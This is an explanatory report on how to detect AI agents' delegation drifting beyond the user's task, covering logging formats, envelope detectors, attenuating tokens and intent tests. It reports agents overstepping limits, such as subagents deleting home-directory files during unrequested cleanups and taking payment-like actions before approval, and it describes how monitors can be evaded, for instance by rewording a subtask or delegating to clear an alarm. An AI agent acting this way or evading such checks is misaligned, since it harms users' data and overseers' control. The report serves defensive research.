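# Detecting when an AI agent's delegation has drifted from its assigned task

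## Delegation by AI agents and how it drifts

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next call, until it stops or something stops it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools can search the web, run commands, edit files or send messages. A tool may also start another agent. The agent that holds the user's task and hands out parts of it is the *orchestrator*, and an agent that another agent starts to do one part is a *subagent*.

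A *handoff* is one act of delegation. It consists of the instruction, tools and permissions that one agent gives another, and the result that comes back. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, only for cases where control of the conversation moves to a specialist agent. The wider definition also covers cases where a manager agent stays in control and calls on specialists, which the guide calls "agents as tools".

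According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a subagent normally starts with an empty conversation. The orchestrator sends it a message describing the job, and the subagent works with its own set of tools and returns a summary. The subagent sees what the user said earlier only if the orchestrator includes it in that message. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. By default, a subagent can start subagents of its own, down to three layers below the main conversation. A subagent's *delegation depth* is the number of handoffs between it and the orchestrator. Up to twenty subagents can run at once, with no limit on the total a session can start.

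In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as assigning authority and responsibility along with the work, and therefore accountability for the outcome. They worry about long delegation chains because each agent may carry out any request that no hard rule forbids, so a small mismatch with the user's intent can pass down the whole chain.

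### Why agents delegate

The simplest reason for an agent to delegate is to save space in its context. That space is limited, and a search through logs or source files fills it with material the agent will not need again. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, directs its main agent to hand such searches to subagents, which use their own context and return a condensed result. Delegation can also make the work more thorough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review collections of files, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600. On average, agents working alone opened 86.9% of the files, while those with subagents opened 97.3%. Reading depth was also higher with subagents, at 87.3% compared with 67.0%.

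Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build whole programs. On randomly drawn tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by an average of about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. The gain could be much larger on hard tasks. When rebuilding a database schema tool, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 47% alone but reached 77% with subagents. Two model generations later, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone and subagents added only 2 points, so how much of a task is worth delegating depends on the model.

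Earlier multi-agent software fixed in advance each agent's role and the points at which agents interacted. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies three coding products (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) in which the main agent decides during the run whether, when and how to start subagents. It starts more of them on harder tasks. Anyone trying to detect drifted delegation in such products therefore usually has no diagram of the intended handoffs to check against.

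### Scope and drift

*Scope* is what the user's request authorises, whether stated or reasonably implied. The *delegation pattern* of a run is who hands what to whom, how often, in what order and how many levels deep. *Delegation drift* is a change in the delegation pattern that takes it outside the scope of the assigned task. It can happen within a single run or build up across many, as when a monthly reporting job adds a data source each quarter until it is reading files unrelated to the report.

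The implied part of scope causes the most trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Similarly, a user who gives an agent full access to a laptop has not asked it to touch everything on the laptop. Limits can also come from the organisation that deploys the agent, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) places between the user and the orchestrator, with the power to prohibit what the user requests.

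Handoffs make it harder for both the orchestrator and the subagent to tell whether work is within scope. Anthropic points out that the task looks fully authorised to the subagent, because the orchestrator's instruction appears where a user's message would. The orchestrator receives a summary of the subagent's work but not the steps. In *SearchSwarm*, the main agent cannot observe a subagent's intermediate work at all.

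*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep their task without an attacker involved. In each of its 600 office tasks, agents must do some preparation but may not take certain actions, such as issuing a payment, until the user approves. Averaged over five models, a single agent took such an action before approval in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for a hierarchy of supervisors. The hierarchy's rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more exposure to tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

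Delegation drift differs from several related terms. Xu and colleagues define *authorization drift* as the weakening or loss of a user's restriction before it reaches the agent that acts under it, even if that agent then does nothing wrong. The nearest equivalent to delegation drift is *authority drift*, which *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses for a widening of delegated scope, as when permission to inspect becomes permission to edit the configuration of a live system. *Goal drift* is a looser term. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, which can happen to a single agent that never delegates.

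A run can also fail without drifting. Li and colleagues followed Kimi Code as it tried to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent assigned 22 subcommands to 20 subagents in one batch and waited for the whole batch to return. It assumed each subagent had two hours, but the entire task had 40 minutes. Time ran out, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. The plan was bad, but every handoff served the task. An agent can also drift while doing good work, for example by producing an excellent document and sending it to the wrong people.

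Attackers can cause similar departures through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Drift describes where the delegation went, whatever the cause, and it can happen without an attacker. The cause may not be clear from records of what the agents did. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) acknowledge that their own logs do not show whether a run that starts accessing new kinds of data reflects harmless initiative, a badly specified task or an adversary.

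Justified replanning is not drift either. An orchestrator that makes an extra handoff to work around a corrupt file or a service outage is still doing what the user asked. A user who approves a wider job changes the scope of the task itself.

Real incidents can involve both drift and error. In July 2026 the developer Joey Kudish reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a task correctly and then begun a cleanup he had never requested. According to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Kudish said that a subagent was given a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from the home directory. The unrequested cleanup was drift, but the bad path would have been an error even if Kudish had asked for the cleanup.

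In a better-known case from the same month, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a home directory during a cleanup task, reportedly because a review subagent expanded a path wrongly (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, attributed such deletions to an "honest mistake", most common where users had enabled full access without a sandbox. Xu and colleagues read the incident as a failure of authorization, since the request covered one project directory. Both explanations of the damage can be right. The case is harder to classify, though, because if the orchestrator gave the subagent a proper task and the subagent then got the path wrong, the delegation itself was sound, and a detector that checks only delegation would have found little evidence of a problem.

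### Unusual and illegitimate

Many detectors measure how unusual a run is, but an unusual run can be legitimate and a common one can be illegitimate.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes questions about large codebases. Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one subagent in 96% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 99%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a tool for delegating but used it in only about 1% of trials. Starting a subagent was rare for Gemini in these trials, but it was entirely proper.

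In *MasDrift*, by contrast, Qwen3.7 Plus executed a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks when it worked under three levels of supervisors. A detector that learned normal behavior from those runs would see such forbidden actions in about a third of them, so it would be unlikely to flag them as unusual.

### Four runs of one task

Mishra and Sharad, who write mainly about logging delegated work, illustrate drift with a user who asks an agent to summarize fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches customer records, then opens the employee pay table and shares a detailed breakdown in a Slack channel with a broad audience. The four invented runs below adapt this example to an orchestrator with subagents. All four use the same request, and words in capitals label the steps.

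In Run A, the expected run, the orchestrator plans the work (PLAN), then starts three subagents: one to read the sales file (READ), one to draft the summary (WRITE) and one to check the draft against the figures (CHECK). The orchestrator delivers the result to the user itself (DELIVER).

In run B the first sales file is broken, so the orchestrator starts a second READ subagent on a replacement. Everything else is the same as in run A.

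Run C goes wrong in several places. The orchestrator starts a subagent to read the employee pay table (PAY) in addition to the READ subagent, and it skips CHECK and DELIVER. The WRITE subagent starts its own subagent, which posts the result to a wide channel (POST).

Run D has the same labels as run A, in the same order. The runs differ in the instruction to the READ subagent, which in run D is to open the pay table.

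| Run | Steps in order | Handoffs | Greatest depth | Within scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PLAN, READ, WRITE, CHECK, DELIVER | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| B | PLAN, READ, READ, WRITE, CHECK, DELIVER | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| C | PLAN, READ, PAY, WRITE, POST | 4 | 2 | No |
| D | PLAN, READ, WRITE, CHECK, DELIVER | 3 | 1 | No |

Run B is unusual but legitimate. Run D is illegitimate, even though it matches run A in every column of the table except the last. It still counts as delegation drift because the pattern includes what one agent hands another, and the READ subagent received an instruction to open salary records. This judgment depends on the user's request, since the pay table might well have been in scope if the user had asked for sales net of staff commission.

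### Scoring a detector

The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate runs that set off an alarm. *Recall* is the share of drifted runs that set one off. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen drifted run higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting as half.

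Suppose a detector counts handoffs and raises an alarm at four or more. It flags one of the two bad runs (C) and one of the two good ones (B), so its false positive rate, recall and precision are all 50%. The AUROC compares each bad run with each good one, counting one point if the bad run has more handoffs and half a point if they tie. C has more handoffs than A and ties with B, while D ties with A and has fewer than B. That makes two points out of four, or an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. A detector like this, which doesn't read what the agents did, is a *content-blind rule*, and any real detector should beat it.

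In practice, reducing false positives can mean missing more real cases. Anthropic tested a classifier that checks a coding agent's individual actions with a fast filter, then takes a slower second look at the ones the filter flagged. The second look cut the false positive rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of overeager actions missed, meaning actions that went past what the user had authorised, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real examples.

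Precision also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, those final rates would produce 83 correct alarms and about 400 false ones per 100,000 actions, so roughly one alarm in six would be correct.

A detector needs a *baseline*, a description of expected delegation to compare the run with. A person may have written it, or software may have learned it from past runs. If the baseline is run A's sequence of labels, run B looks wrong and run D looks fine. With a baseline learned from Claude's runs in *SWE Atlas*, a detector would flag nearly every Gemini run as unusual for having no subagent. The user's request is the natural standard, but "summarise fourth-quarter sales" does not mention pay tables or channels, so someone or something has to work out what the request rules out. Readers need to know a detection method's baseline before they can interpret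 its alarms.

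## What a log must record

A detector can compare a delegation with a baseline only if it can identify which actions belong to that delegation. A log can list every action an agent takes without recording which delegation each one belongs to.

Most organisations keep two kinds of record. A tool's *audit log* lists who did what to which file or channel, when, and with what result. A tracing system follows work from one program to another, storing each timed step as a *span*. It records which span started which and gives connected spans the same *trace identifier*. The *trace* of a whole agent run is the time-ordered record of its messages, tool calls and handoffs. It can contain many trace identifiers because each tool or program may start a new one.

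### Six events and two delegations

Mishra and Sharad treat a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. They imagine one agent working under two grants at once, so the actions it takes under each are interleaved in the log. The last two columns below show two ways of dividing the six events between delegations 1 and 2.

| Event | Action | Trace identifier | Division by trace | Another division |
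|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a Drive file | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Read a Slack channel | B | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Read another Drive file | A | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Read a Confluence page | B | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Post to Slack | B | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Write to a Drive file | A | 1 | 2 |

Both divisions fit the log, but only the last column shows the same job reading the Drive files and posting to Slack. Someone investigating a leak from those files would want to know which division is right, but couldn't tell from this log.

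The last column differs from the published example. Mishra and Sharad assign all the Drive actions to delegation 1, but those are exactly the actions with trace identifier A, so their two divisions are the same. Swapping the last two events fixes the example. Six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways if each delegation gets at least one, and the log is consistent with all of them.

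Their general result, which they call *non-identifiability*, does not depend on the example. Let E be the set of events, R_causal the links showing which event caused which, and attr the logged attributes of each event, such as actor, action, resource and time. Let D be the set of delegations and R_auth the assignment of events to delegations. Logging is then a function that takes in all five and drops the last two:

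F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

For any given log with at least two events, F gives the same output for every assignment, so nobody can infer the true assignment from the log.

The result depends almost entirely on the premise that no logged attribute encodes delegation membership. If a company runs every delegation under its own service account, the account name identifies the delegation and the result no longer applies. The proof doesn't measure how well an analyst could guess. Two Drive reads followed by a Drive write look like one job, and often are. Guessing gets harder when jobs overlap and there are more trace identifiers. In another of the paper's examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a sales channel, posts a draft summary and writes a report, with a new trace identifier each time. Grouping those five events by time gives one job, grouping by tool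 gives two, and grouping by trace identifier gives five.

### What caused an action and who authorised it

Mishra and Sharad separate two structures that logs tend to merge. The *execution graph* has events as nodes, with edges from causes to effects. The *authority graph* has delegations as nodes, with an edge from each delegation to any created under it.

In run C, the authority graph starts with the user's delegation to the orchestrator. The orchestrator delegates to the READ, PAY and WRITE subagents, and the WRITE subagent delegates to the subagent that performs POST. If the posting subagent runs in a separate program that starts a new trace identifier, the execution graph splits into two unconnected pieces, but the authority graph still connects the post to the user's request. In run A, if all three subagents run inside one program, their actions may share a trace identifier even though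 each subagent has its own delegation.

A session or task identifier has similar problems. One delegation produces several sessions when its agents run in separate programs or when work is retried. A flat identifier also can't show that one delegation came from another. Writing a delegation identifier into the log as free text helps only a little, because someone still has to control who can create these identifiers, and the log still has to distinguish an action nobody delegated from one whose delegation wasn't recorded.

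Older work on *provenance*, the recorded history of where something came from, provides a vocabulary for part of what a log must record. Surapani and colleagues point out that its "acted on behalf of" relation corresponds exactly to a link in the delegation chain, so following these relations back recovers the whole chain. According to Mishra and Sharad, the provenance standard PROV does not specify how to attach delegations to actions or how to treat gaps in coverage.

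### The requirements and the event format

Mishra and Sharad call a system *delegation-observable* if an investigator can recover, for every delegation, all the events that happened under it and its descendants without guessing from timestamps. They derive four requirements:

- Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier.
- The log keeps authority separate from causation, so that one delegation can cover many trace identifiers and one trace identifier can cover many delegations.
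- The log links each delegation to its parent, so that a single query can collect a delegation and everything below it.
- Different tools' names for similar operations map to a shared vocabulary. Adding a member to a folder and creating a link to it both count as "share", for example.

In their assessment, audit logs meet only the last of these, and only in part. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing, partly meets the first and last because its spans can carry a delegation identifier, but the standard does not define one.

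Their event format gives each action a time, an event identifier and the fields below. The right-hand column shows how the POST step in run C might look.

| Field | Required? | Meaning | POST in run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation identifier | Yes | The grant of authority behind the action | d4 |
| Parent delegation | No | The delegation it came from | d3 (WRITE) |
| User | Yes | The person whose authority started the chain | The requester |
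| Agent | Yes | The agent's stable name | Posting subagent |
| Tool | Yes | The family of tool | Slack |
| Normalised action | Yes | Read, write, share or invoke, with optional extensions | Share |
| Resource class | No | The type of thing acted on | Message |
| Sensitivity | No | A label such as internal or confidential | Confidential |

The parent delegation field is optional, but without it nobody can trace the post back to WRITE. Resource class and sensitivity are also optional, though drift detection depends heavily on both. The format has no dedicated field for what a delegation permits, so an investigator can see that the post happened under d4 but has to look elsewhere to learn whether d4 allowed posting.

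*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls for a fuller log that records the user's authority, the chain of delegations, each access to data, and which results an agent combined to produce the final output. In run C, the last item would show whether the salary figures reached the Slack post.

### Who should write the record

Mishra and Sharad put a *gateway* between the agents and their tools. It creates each delegation identifier, ties it to an authenticated user and attaches it to every tool call made under that delegation, including calls by subagents. When a call arrives with no delegation, the gateway logs it as unbound. It treats anything the agents report about themselves as an untrusted hint. (Signed delegation tokens, in which each agent signs its own link in the chain, can also serve as a lineage record.)

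There is good reason not to rely on agents to record lineage. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested whether agents preserved the source of a handoff and the permission governing it as work moved through chains of different depths. Complete lineage, which required a correct report from every agent role, was preserved in 178 of 840 delegation graphs (21%).

A gateway still doesn't record calls that bypass it, such as those an agent makes directly to an outside service, though an investigator may notice that events from an expected tool are missing. *ExecWeave* (2026) raises a related problem with spans, which may record what a program declared it was doing without establishing what happened on the machine. It proposes monitoring the operating system as well.

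### Detecting drift from the envelope

With these fields in place, Mishra and Sharad can define a simple detector. A delegation's *envelope* is the set of all combinations of tool class, action, resource class and sensitivity that appear in events under that delegation or its descendants:

Env(d) = {(tool class, action, resource class, sensitivity) for every event under d or a descendant of d}

Drift occurs when the envelope grows in a monitored way but the log contains no event that widened the agent's authority. This growth might be a new class of resource, a first write or share, or a higher sensitivity label.

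The detector builds a baseline envelope from the early events of the delegation. It looks for later combinations that are missing from the baseline and that the operator considers high-impact, such as sharing something outside the company. If it finds one, it flags the delegation unless the lineage contains an approval that covers the change. The paper lets the operator decide how long the early phase lasts and what counts as high-impact.

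To apply this to the four runs, suppose the early phase ends when the first subagent finishes. The sales file is labeled "internal" and the pay table "confidential". The operator treats reading confidential data and posting to a shared channel as high-impact. The last column uses the complete envelope of run A as the baseline instead of the early events.

| Run | High-impact combinations after the first subagent | Flagged against early events? | Flagged against run A? |
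|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No | No |
| B | None | No | No |
| C | Reading the pay table, posting to Slack | Yes | Yes |
| D | None | No | Yes |

Run B passes because reading a replacement sales file adds no new combination to the envelope. The earlier handoff-counting rule would have flagged Run B. Run C sets off an alarm at PAY, so an operator watching live could stop the run before the post.

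Run D is the difficult one to detect. Its step labels match those of run A, and the two runs look different only because a gateway logs which table the subagent opened. The detector still misses run D when the baseline comes from early events, because the subagent reads the pay table first and that read becomes part of the baseline. Comparing run D with run A catches it, but the same comparison might also flag a run that searched customer records to break down the sales figures, a search Mishra and Sharad consider plausible for this task.

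Catching run D also depends on the optional fields. If the log lists both the sales file and the pay table as spreadsheets, with no sensitivity labels, runs A and D have the same envelope.

An envelope is a set, so it holds no counts, and reading ten thousand customer records adds the same combination as reading one. An envelope also can't reveal missing work, so the rule would not detect that run C skipped CHECK. An insider can also split the work across delegations so that each envelope looks narrow. Mishra and Sharad give the example of ten delegations that each read one sensitive document and an eleventh that shares the material. An analyst would have to combine events by user to see the whole pattern.

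The rule's weak point is what counts as widening authority. Mishra and Sharad give a new delegation that broadens scope as one example. But in run C, WRITE issues a new delegation when it starts the posting subagent. If that counts, an agent can clear its own alarm by delegating. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agent systems, avoids this by giving a subagent only the authority shared by every link in the chain above it. Under this limit, a handoff between agents can never widen authority, and the detector should accept approvals only from someone with the authority to give them.

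### Intent

The logs that Mishra and Sharad propose don't show the intent behind an action. If prompt injection makes an agent share a file, the log attributes the share to whatever delegation the agent was working under. Their model also doesn't determine whether the action complied with policy, and the gateway doesn't need to read prompts or file contents.

In run D, the log shows that the READ subagent opened the pay table, but not whether the orchestrator told it to. An investigator therefore can't tell whether the delegation drifted or the subagent made a mistake. The Shumer case has the same problem. *SARC* would record the agent that chose an action separately from the agent that carried it out, which would help if the system could fill in both fields correctly.

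### What the evaluation measured

Mishra and Sharad tested how badly ordinary logs perform when delegations overlap. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents working with a million files, and gave trace identifiers to 60–80% of events. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each: parallel reads across several tools, work split among several agents, and work with many retries.

They then tried three ways to recover each delegation's events: grouping them by trace identifier, grouping events close together in time, and combining both with information about the user, agent and tool. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method put in the right group. The table gives medians.

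| Workflow | Recall, trace identifiers | Recall, time window | Recall, combined | Unconnected pieces per delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| Several agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Many retries | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 55 |

A typical delegation with parallel reads broke into 35 causally unconnected pieces, so grouping by trace identifier found only about 6% of its events. In the workflow with several agents, however, the simulation produced one connected piece per delegation, and trace identifiers worked perfectly well. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of the setup. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether delegations split across traces when subagents are involved, which is the case that matters most for detecting delegation drift.

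The other two methods' perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because the paper doesn't report precision. A method that put every event in the log into one group would also have a recall of 1.

The paper also reports how many groupings remain consistent with the log. For the workflow with several agents, the median was 1 with trace identifiers, 10,856 with time windows and 107,718 with the combined method. These numbers are hard to interpret because the measure is defined only in terms of the log, so it should not vary by method, and the non-identifiability result implies that the log alone can't narrow the possibilities to one. Also, in the discussion, 10,856 is the figure for trace identifiers, but the results table lists it under time windows.

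The proposed format scores perfectly on both measures for every event the gateway covers. This result is guaranteed because the gateway writes the correct answer into the log, and the simulation was not meant to test it.

Mishra and Sharad measured the overhead in a small deployment with real tool calls and about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls, though they expect the overhead to grow in production. Queries also became simpler to write. A query for drift took 2 operations, compared with 7 to 11 on ordinary logs, and tracing lineage took 1 or 2 instead of 5 to 8.

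The paper includes no set of drifted and legitimate runs on which to measure the envelope rule's recall or false positives, so the rule's accuracy at detecting drift is unknown.

### What current tracing standards record

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a common set of span names and attributes for AI agents. A program that calls an agent records an "invoke agent" span. The span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, a conversation identifier, the model and the number of tokens. The span can also hold the messages, system instructions and tool definitions if the operator opts in. A separate "invoke workflow" span groups several agents working together, for frameworks that can reliably identify such a group.

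These attributes don't include a delegation identifier, a parent delegation or the authority granted. The conversation identifier is a session identifier, so it has the weaknesses already described. The opt-in messages could be very useful for checking what one agent told another, although the conventions warn that they are likely to contain sensitive information.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and on August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

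Tools can make handoffs clearer within the existing conventions. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises having the calling agent emit the "invoke agent" span and the agent it calls emit its own spans under its own name. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) goes further and records a handoff from a planning agent to a coding agent as two spans, one for sending and one for receiving.

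Nested spans don't establish that one agent handed work to another. In April 2026, Krishnachaitanyakc, a contributor to the project, pointed out in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* that nesting shows only that one agent ran while the other was running. The inner agent may have started for an unrelated reason. The proposed attribute would mark each call as coming from another agent or directly from a user or program. This would identify handoffs but wouldn't record the authority under which they were made.

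Logs often lack even the basic links between agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working system in which five agents use OpenTelemetry but each writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods record local activity extensively but record interactions between agents and the permissions behind their actions less consistently.

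One missing field can make it impossible to trace a delegation back to the agent that started it. AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*, a design note for an agent framework, describes an event for nested delegations that records the delegation's depth but not its parent. In run C, such an event would show that the posting subagent was at depth two, but not whether READ, PAY or WRITE had started it.

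*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes adding delegation lineage to the data that OpenTelemetry already carries from one program to the next. A detector could then connect the post to WRITE, and the tracing system would not have to be replaced. To decide whether WRITE was allowed to start that subagent, the detector would still need a statement of what the delegation allowed.

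## Written limits on delegation

Before a run starts, an operator can write down what a delegation allows. Software then compares each handoff or tool call with that statement. Most systems of this kind block whatever fails the comparison, so one rule both controls the agents and detects their departures. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also describes a softer setting for one check, which allows the action and logs the deviation, so the limit only detects departures.

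### Kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six kinds of delegation. The right-hand column applies each one to the sales task.

| Kind | What the recipient may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything the giver may do | Open any file the user can open |
| Scoped | Only some actions, or use only some resources | Read the fourth-quarter sales folder |
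| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | Read it from the company network |
| Depth-bounded | Hand work on at most K more times | With K = 0, READ cannot start a subagent |
| Temporal | Act only within a set time | Read it during the next hour |
| Group | Act only if several people approve | Open the pay table if finance and HR both agree |

An operator can combine several of these limits. Surapani and colleagues use the term *authorisation envelope* for a document that sets the bounds for one task, including the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and delegation depth. Mishra and Sharad's envelope instead lists what a delegation has done. A detector can compare the two and flag any logged action outside the authorised set, without data from past runs.

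### Attenuation

*Attenuation* means that each handoff may pass on no more authority than the giver holds. If σ_i is the set of actions permitted at step i of a chain, the rule is:

σ_(i+1) ⊆ σ_i

Systems usually enforce these limits with *tokens*, which are signed digital permits. An ordinary signed web token can't be changed after signing, so an agent that delegates with one has to pass on all the permissions it grants. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses a type of token that an agent can restrict before passing it on. In its example, an orchestrator restricts its token to a "Projects" domain and gives it to a manager agent. The manager further restricts the token to reading only and gives it to a database agent.

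Each restriction changes the token's signature through HMAC, a kind of keyed checksum:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, "domain=Projects")

The manager receives the restriction and the new signature, but not the old signature. It can add another restriction by repeating the calculation, but it can't work backwards to remove one. The issuer holds the original key, so it can check the result by recomputing the whole series.

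*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends narrowing authority at every handoff and checking it again at every privileged action. Otherwise, an agent that lacks a permission could get another agent to act for it, or launch a new one that has the permission.

"Narrower" is easy to define for sets of files, but harder for permissions that combine actions and resources. For example, permission to edit one budget is neither narrower nor wider than permission to read every budget. Ibrahim and Li let whoever designs the policy for each domain decide which permissions count as narrower.

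Attenuation also doesn't show that a handoff serves the task. If the user can open the pay table and gives the orchestrator full delegation, the orchestrator can pass on permission to read that table without breaking the rule. Runs C and D could therefore attenuate correctly at every step.

### Verifying a chain of tokens

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) defines a token for delegation between government agencies and their contractors. The table shows how the token's main fields might look when the orchestrator hands work to READ in run A.

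| Field | Meaning | Handoff to READ |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination | Who gives and who receives | Orchestrator, READ subagent |
| Authority scope | Permitted actions | Read sales records |
| Intent vector | The purpose as text and as a list of numbers encoding it | "Read the fourth-quarter sales file" |
| Policy set | Security rules that must keep applying | Keep data inside the company |
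| Parent hash | A fingerprint of the previous token | Hash of the orchestrator's token |
| Expiry | When the token stops working | One hour after issue |
| Signature | Proof of who issued it | Signed by the delegation service |

A valid chain starts with a human, and the recipient of each token gives the next one. Each token also contains the hash of the one before it, so altering a token breaks its link to the next. Each new token can narrow the authority scope and add policies, but it cannot widen the scope or remove policies.

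In Patil's design, a central service signs every token. The service is ordinary software that doesn't follow natural-language instructions, so a planted instruction can't make it sign. Before signing, it checks that the recipient is registered, the requested scope fits inside the parent's, the subtask is consistent with the user's goal, the policies still hold and the parent token hasn't expired.

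Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, have each delegating agent sign its own handoffs instead. A child token must keep the parent's action a and resource r. Its call budget b and expiry time e may not increase, and its remaining delegation depth d must fall:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Because the depth falls every time, no chain can continue forever. When a subagent tries to use a tool, the gateway verifies its chain as follows:

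1. It checks the signature on the subagent's token.
2. It compares that token with a snapshot of the parent's limits, taken when the handoff happened.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the token.
4. It repeats these checks at each handoff back towards the root.
5. It checks the root token's signature against the key of the policy engine that issued it.

The system allows the call only if every step succeeds. Checking a three-level chain took a median of about 0.15 milliseconds. In small controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

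In run C, WRITE has a token for writing a document. It can't turn this into a token for posting to Slack, because the action and resource would change. The posting subagent would have to ask the policy engine for a new token, and a refusal would go into the audit log. Refusals also lower the agent's trust score. By default, three anomalies lower a score of 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27, at which point the system isolates the agent.

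*AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, requires each handoff to include a description of its purpose. This would help with run D, where the event log lacks the orchestrator's instruction. But as Patil points out, *AIP* doesn't model whether the user's intent is preserved across the chain of handoffs.

### Testing intent

Patil's service does test this. It compares each subtask with the user's original goal, so small changes of wording along a chain can't move the standard. The test has three layers:

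1. A filter looks for suspicious words and phrases, such as "exfiltrate" or "by race".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal. It receives the statement that the agent performs only tasks supporting the goal, followed by the statement that it is now performing the subtask.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, the service ignores it when the subtask contains a harmless-sounding word such as "verify", "calculate" or "generate" and no suspicious ones.

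The third layer reduces false alarms on legitimate subtasks that change the subject but also makes the test easy to evade. In run D, an instruction to "calculate totals from the pay table" would probably pass even if the model found a contradiction.

Patil's benchmark contains 150 attacks and 366 legitimate scenarios. With an off-the-shelf model, the intent test caught 20 attacks, or 13.3%. The benchmark has exactly 20 attacks designed to contain suspicious keywords, so the model may have caught nothing beyond what the keyword filter caught.

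Fine-tuning the model on 190 examples of government delegation raised its detection of malicious subtasks from 1.7% to 88.3% in cross-validation. The results table also lists 88.3% for the 150 benchmark attacks, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure appears to come from the cross-validation. In a stress test with 23 carefully paraphrased attacks, the intent test caught only 13%.

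The rest of the system did much better. Each permission comes with a list of the calls and output types it allows. Enforcing those lists caught all 150 attacks with no false alarms, even without the intent test. Patil acknowledges designing each attack category so that at least one of the checks could catch it, which makes a perfect score unsurprising.

Some instructions don't contain enough information for any test of their wording. Patil gives the example "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. (Larger models can review a handoff with more context, but they would still need something beyond that sentence.)

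### Delegation budgets

A permission to read customer records doesn't say how many. Muruaga adds a *delegation budget* with six ceilings:

- The depth of delegation.
- The total potential damage, or "blast radius".
- The number of irreversible effects.
- The sensitivity of the data.
- The combination of work across domains.
- The cost of computing.

The infrastructure sets these ceilings when the session starts, and agents can't change them. The ceilings can only stay the same or fall as work moves down the chain. What the parent has already used also counts against the child's limits.

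Each resource gets a blast-radius score from 0 to 1. By default, the score is 0.4 times the resource's reach (how many people and systems it affects), plus 0.4 times how irreversible the damage would be, plus 0.2 times the resource's sensitivity. Muruaga scores a customer's personal record at 0.72, a shared team document at 0.40 and a user's calendar entry at 0.14.

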